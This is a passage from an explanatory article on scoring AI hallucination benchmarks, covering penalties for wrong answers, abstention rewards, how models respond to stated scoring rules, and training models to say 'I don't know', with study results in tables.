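| Model C | 90% | 59% | 5.9% | 93.8% |
| Model D | 40% | 11% | 6.6% | 85.8% |

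C has more than five times D's hallucination rate, but it makes fewer errors and its answers are more reliable. This happens because the two models' rates have different denominators, as with reversals in overall accuracy.

The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still gets 20 wrong but declines only 10, so its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

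The rate is still useful. If two models each have 60% accuracy, one with a 59% rate answers 23.6% of all questions wrongly, while one with a 10% rate answers only 4% wrongly. GPT-6.2 Astra was very accurate, second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on this test, so it must have answered well under 59% of all questions wrongly.

Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. But the rate also includes mistakes that a model makes with high confidence, and discouraging guesses won't remove those.

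AA-Omniscience also has an overall index that gives credit for abstaining and subtracts one point for each wrong answer. According to Ravikumar, only three of 36 models scored above zero on it in 2025, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest AA-Omniscience score (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

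### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

A penalty applied only during scoring can change a model's score but not its answers. Several researchers have therefore stated the penalty in the prompt, and their results conflict.

Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could say "I don't know". The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA and the medical exam MedQA. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 99% confidence. A model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question, while abstaining on every question would score zero.

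These models may have ignored the penalty or been almost certain of every answer. The researchers favour the first explanation, partly because some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but still answered. Faulty questions in GSM8K could explain some of the errors, since even a well-calibrated model would be confident in a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

Kalai and colleagues tested four newer models on SimpleQA and found that they responded more to a stated scoring rule. The table shows the mean score, with a penalty of 1, when the prompt stated the rule and when it did not.

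| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when told the scoring rule, and they abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but still not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

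The two studies used different models and different questions, and either difference could explain the conflict. A model may be better at detecting that it can't recall an obscure date than at detecting an error in its own arithmetic. Nobody seems to have tested the same models on both sets of questions.

Stating the rule also affected ordinary accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37% when the prompt didn't mention guessing and 46% when it stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, a nine-point gain that is larger than most differences between leading models.

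Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated rule, this lowered accuracy for all four models (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), which would discourage a developer from using it. With a stated rule, it raised the score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because there the researchers replaced abstaining with picking the better of the two answers, which doesn't lower accuracy the way abstaining does.

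### Training models to abstain

Training has larger effects than prompting. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell by about a percentage point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems. They also trained a single model to adjust to the penalty given in the prompt, but it adjusted only weakly.

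The training can also go too far. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) added "I don't know" as a fifth option to medical exam questions. In training, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for an abstention, and they varied r. If the model's chance of being correct is p, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2.

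| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 2B abstains | Qwen 4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

In the first row, the threshold equals the chance level for four options, so even a blind guess does as well as abstaining, and neither model abstains. Granite's collapse into always abstaining may be close to the best that model could do, since it got only about 47% of the questions right before training. If it can't tell which of its answers are right, it should stop answering once the threshold passes 47%.

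Qwen did better because it could partly tell when it was likely to be wrong. Trained with the highest reward, it got 48% right and 10.3% wrong, compared with 65.4% and 27.3% for the untrained model with the same five options. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the trained and untrained versions score almost the same, 0.377 and 0.381. With a penalty of 3, the trained version scores 0.17 and the untrained one −0.17. These figures are rough because the test had only about 100 questions.

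Terven and colleagues compared two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain. Training the model itself gave no consistent gain, but training a separate component to decide which answers to release worked better than a filter based on the model's confidence. On trivia questions, the component raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers among those released from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, of search-engine questions, it still beat the filter but did worse than never answering. A component trained to select answers to one kind of question may not select them well for another.

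### Who should set the penalty?

The penalty can decide the ranking. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models with penalties of 1 and 2, in points out of 100. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
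| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |

With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first among the eight models, although it answered only a quarter of the questions and got most of those wrong. A program that always says "I don't know" would beat every model at both penalties. These low scores reflect the choice of questions as much as the models' ability, because SimpleQA's questions were selected from those that models tended to miss. The same models could have scored well above zero on easier questions.

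Penalizing wrong answers can change rankings even among systems that rarely make mistakes. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial systems that look up answers in a set of documents, including one from their own company. All three were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they attempted. Google's system had the highest accuracy, 96.8% against 94.8% for OpenAI's. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, OpenAI's came first because it more often declined questions it would have gotten wrong, though its lead narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The systems weren't told about the penalty, so the test measured their default behavior, which is what most customers will see.

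Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does, but a benchmark's designers don't know who will use the model or for what. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold in each question. The threshold can be fairly arbitrary, because a good model would adjust to any value. But as they acknowledge in the 2026 paper, real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model that abstains sensibly only when the prompt states a threshold doesn't solve the problem for these users.

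Ravikumar would instead publish scores for a range of penalties and let readers choose the penalty that suits them. This needs no new testing, since anyone can calculate the score for any penalty from the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. However, these scores can't show how a model would have behaved if it had known the penalty.

There is a good case for penalizing wrong answers more in some categories than in others. An invented drug dose can injure someone, while a wrong answer about a football final usually harms no one, and in a pub quiz people want a guess. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help.

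But a penalty of 100 is very high. Under it, a model that is 98% sure of its answer scores better by abstaining, which makes sense only if the patient has a better source of advice. If the alternative is a doctor who is right 95% of the time, or no doctor at all, abstaining does more harm than answering. The value of an abstention depends on the alternative, and a scoring rule that fixes it at zero doesn't account for this.

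Penalties that differ by category also change how much each category counts. If the threshold is 90% in medicine and 50% in trivia, a wrong answer loses 9 points in medicine and 1 in trivia. In a plain average, one medical error then cancels out nine correct answers in either category. The evaluator could set the same thresholds by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 0.9 in medicine or 0.5 in trivia for an abstention. The models would rank the same within each category, but a medical error would score 0.9 below an abstention and a trivia error 0.5 below, so one medical error would count as much as 1.8 trivia errors instead of nine. The evaluator therefore has to decide how to weigh medicine against trivia separately from choosing the thresholds.
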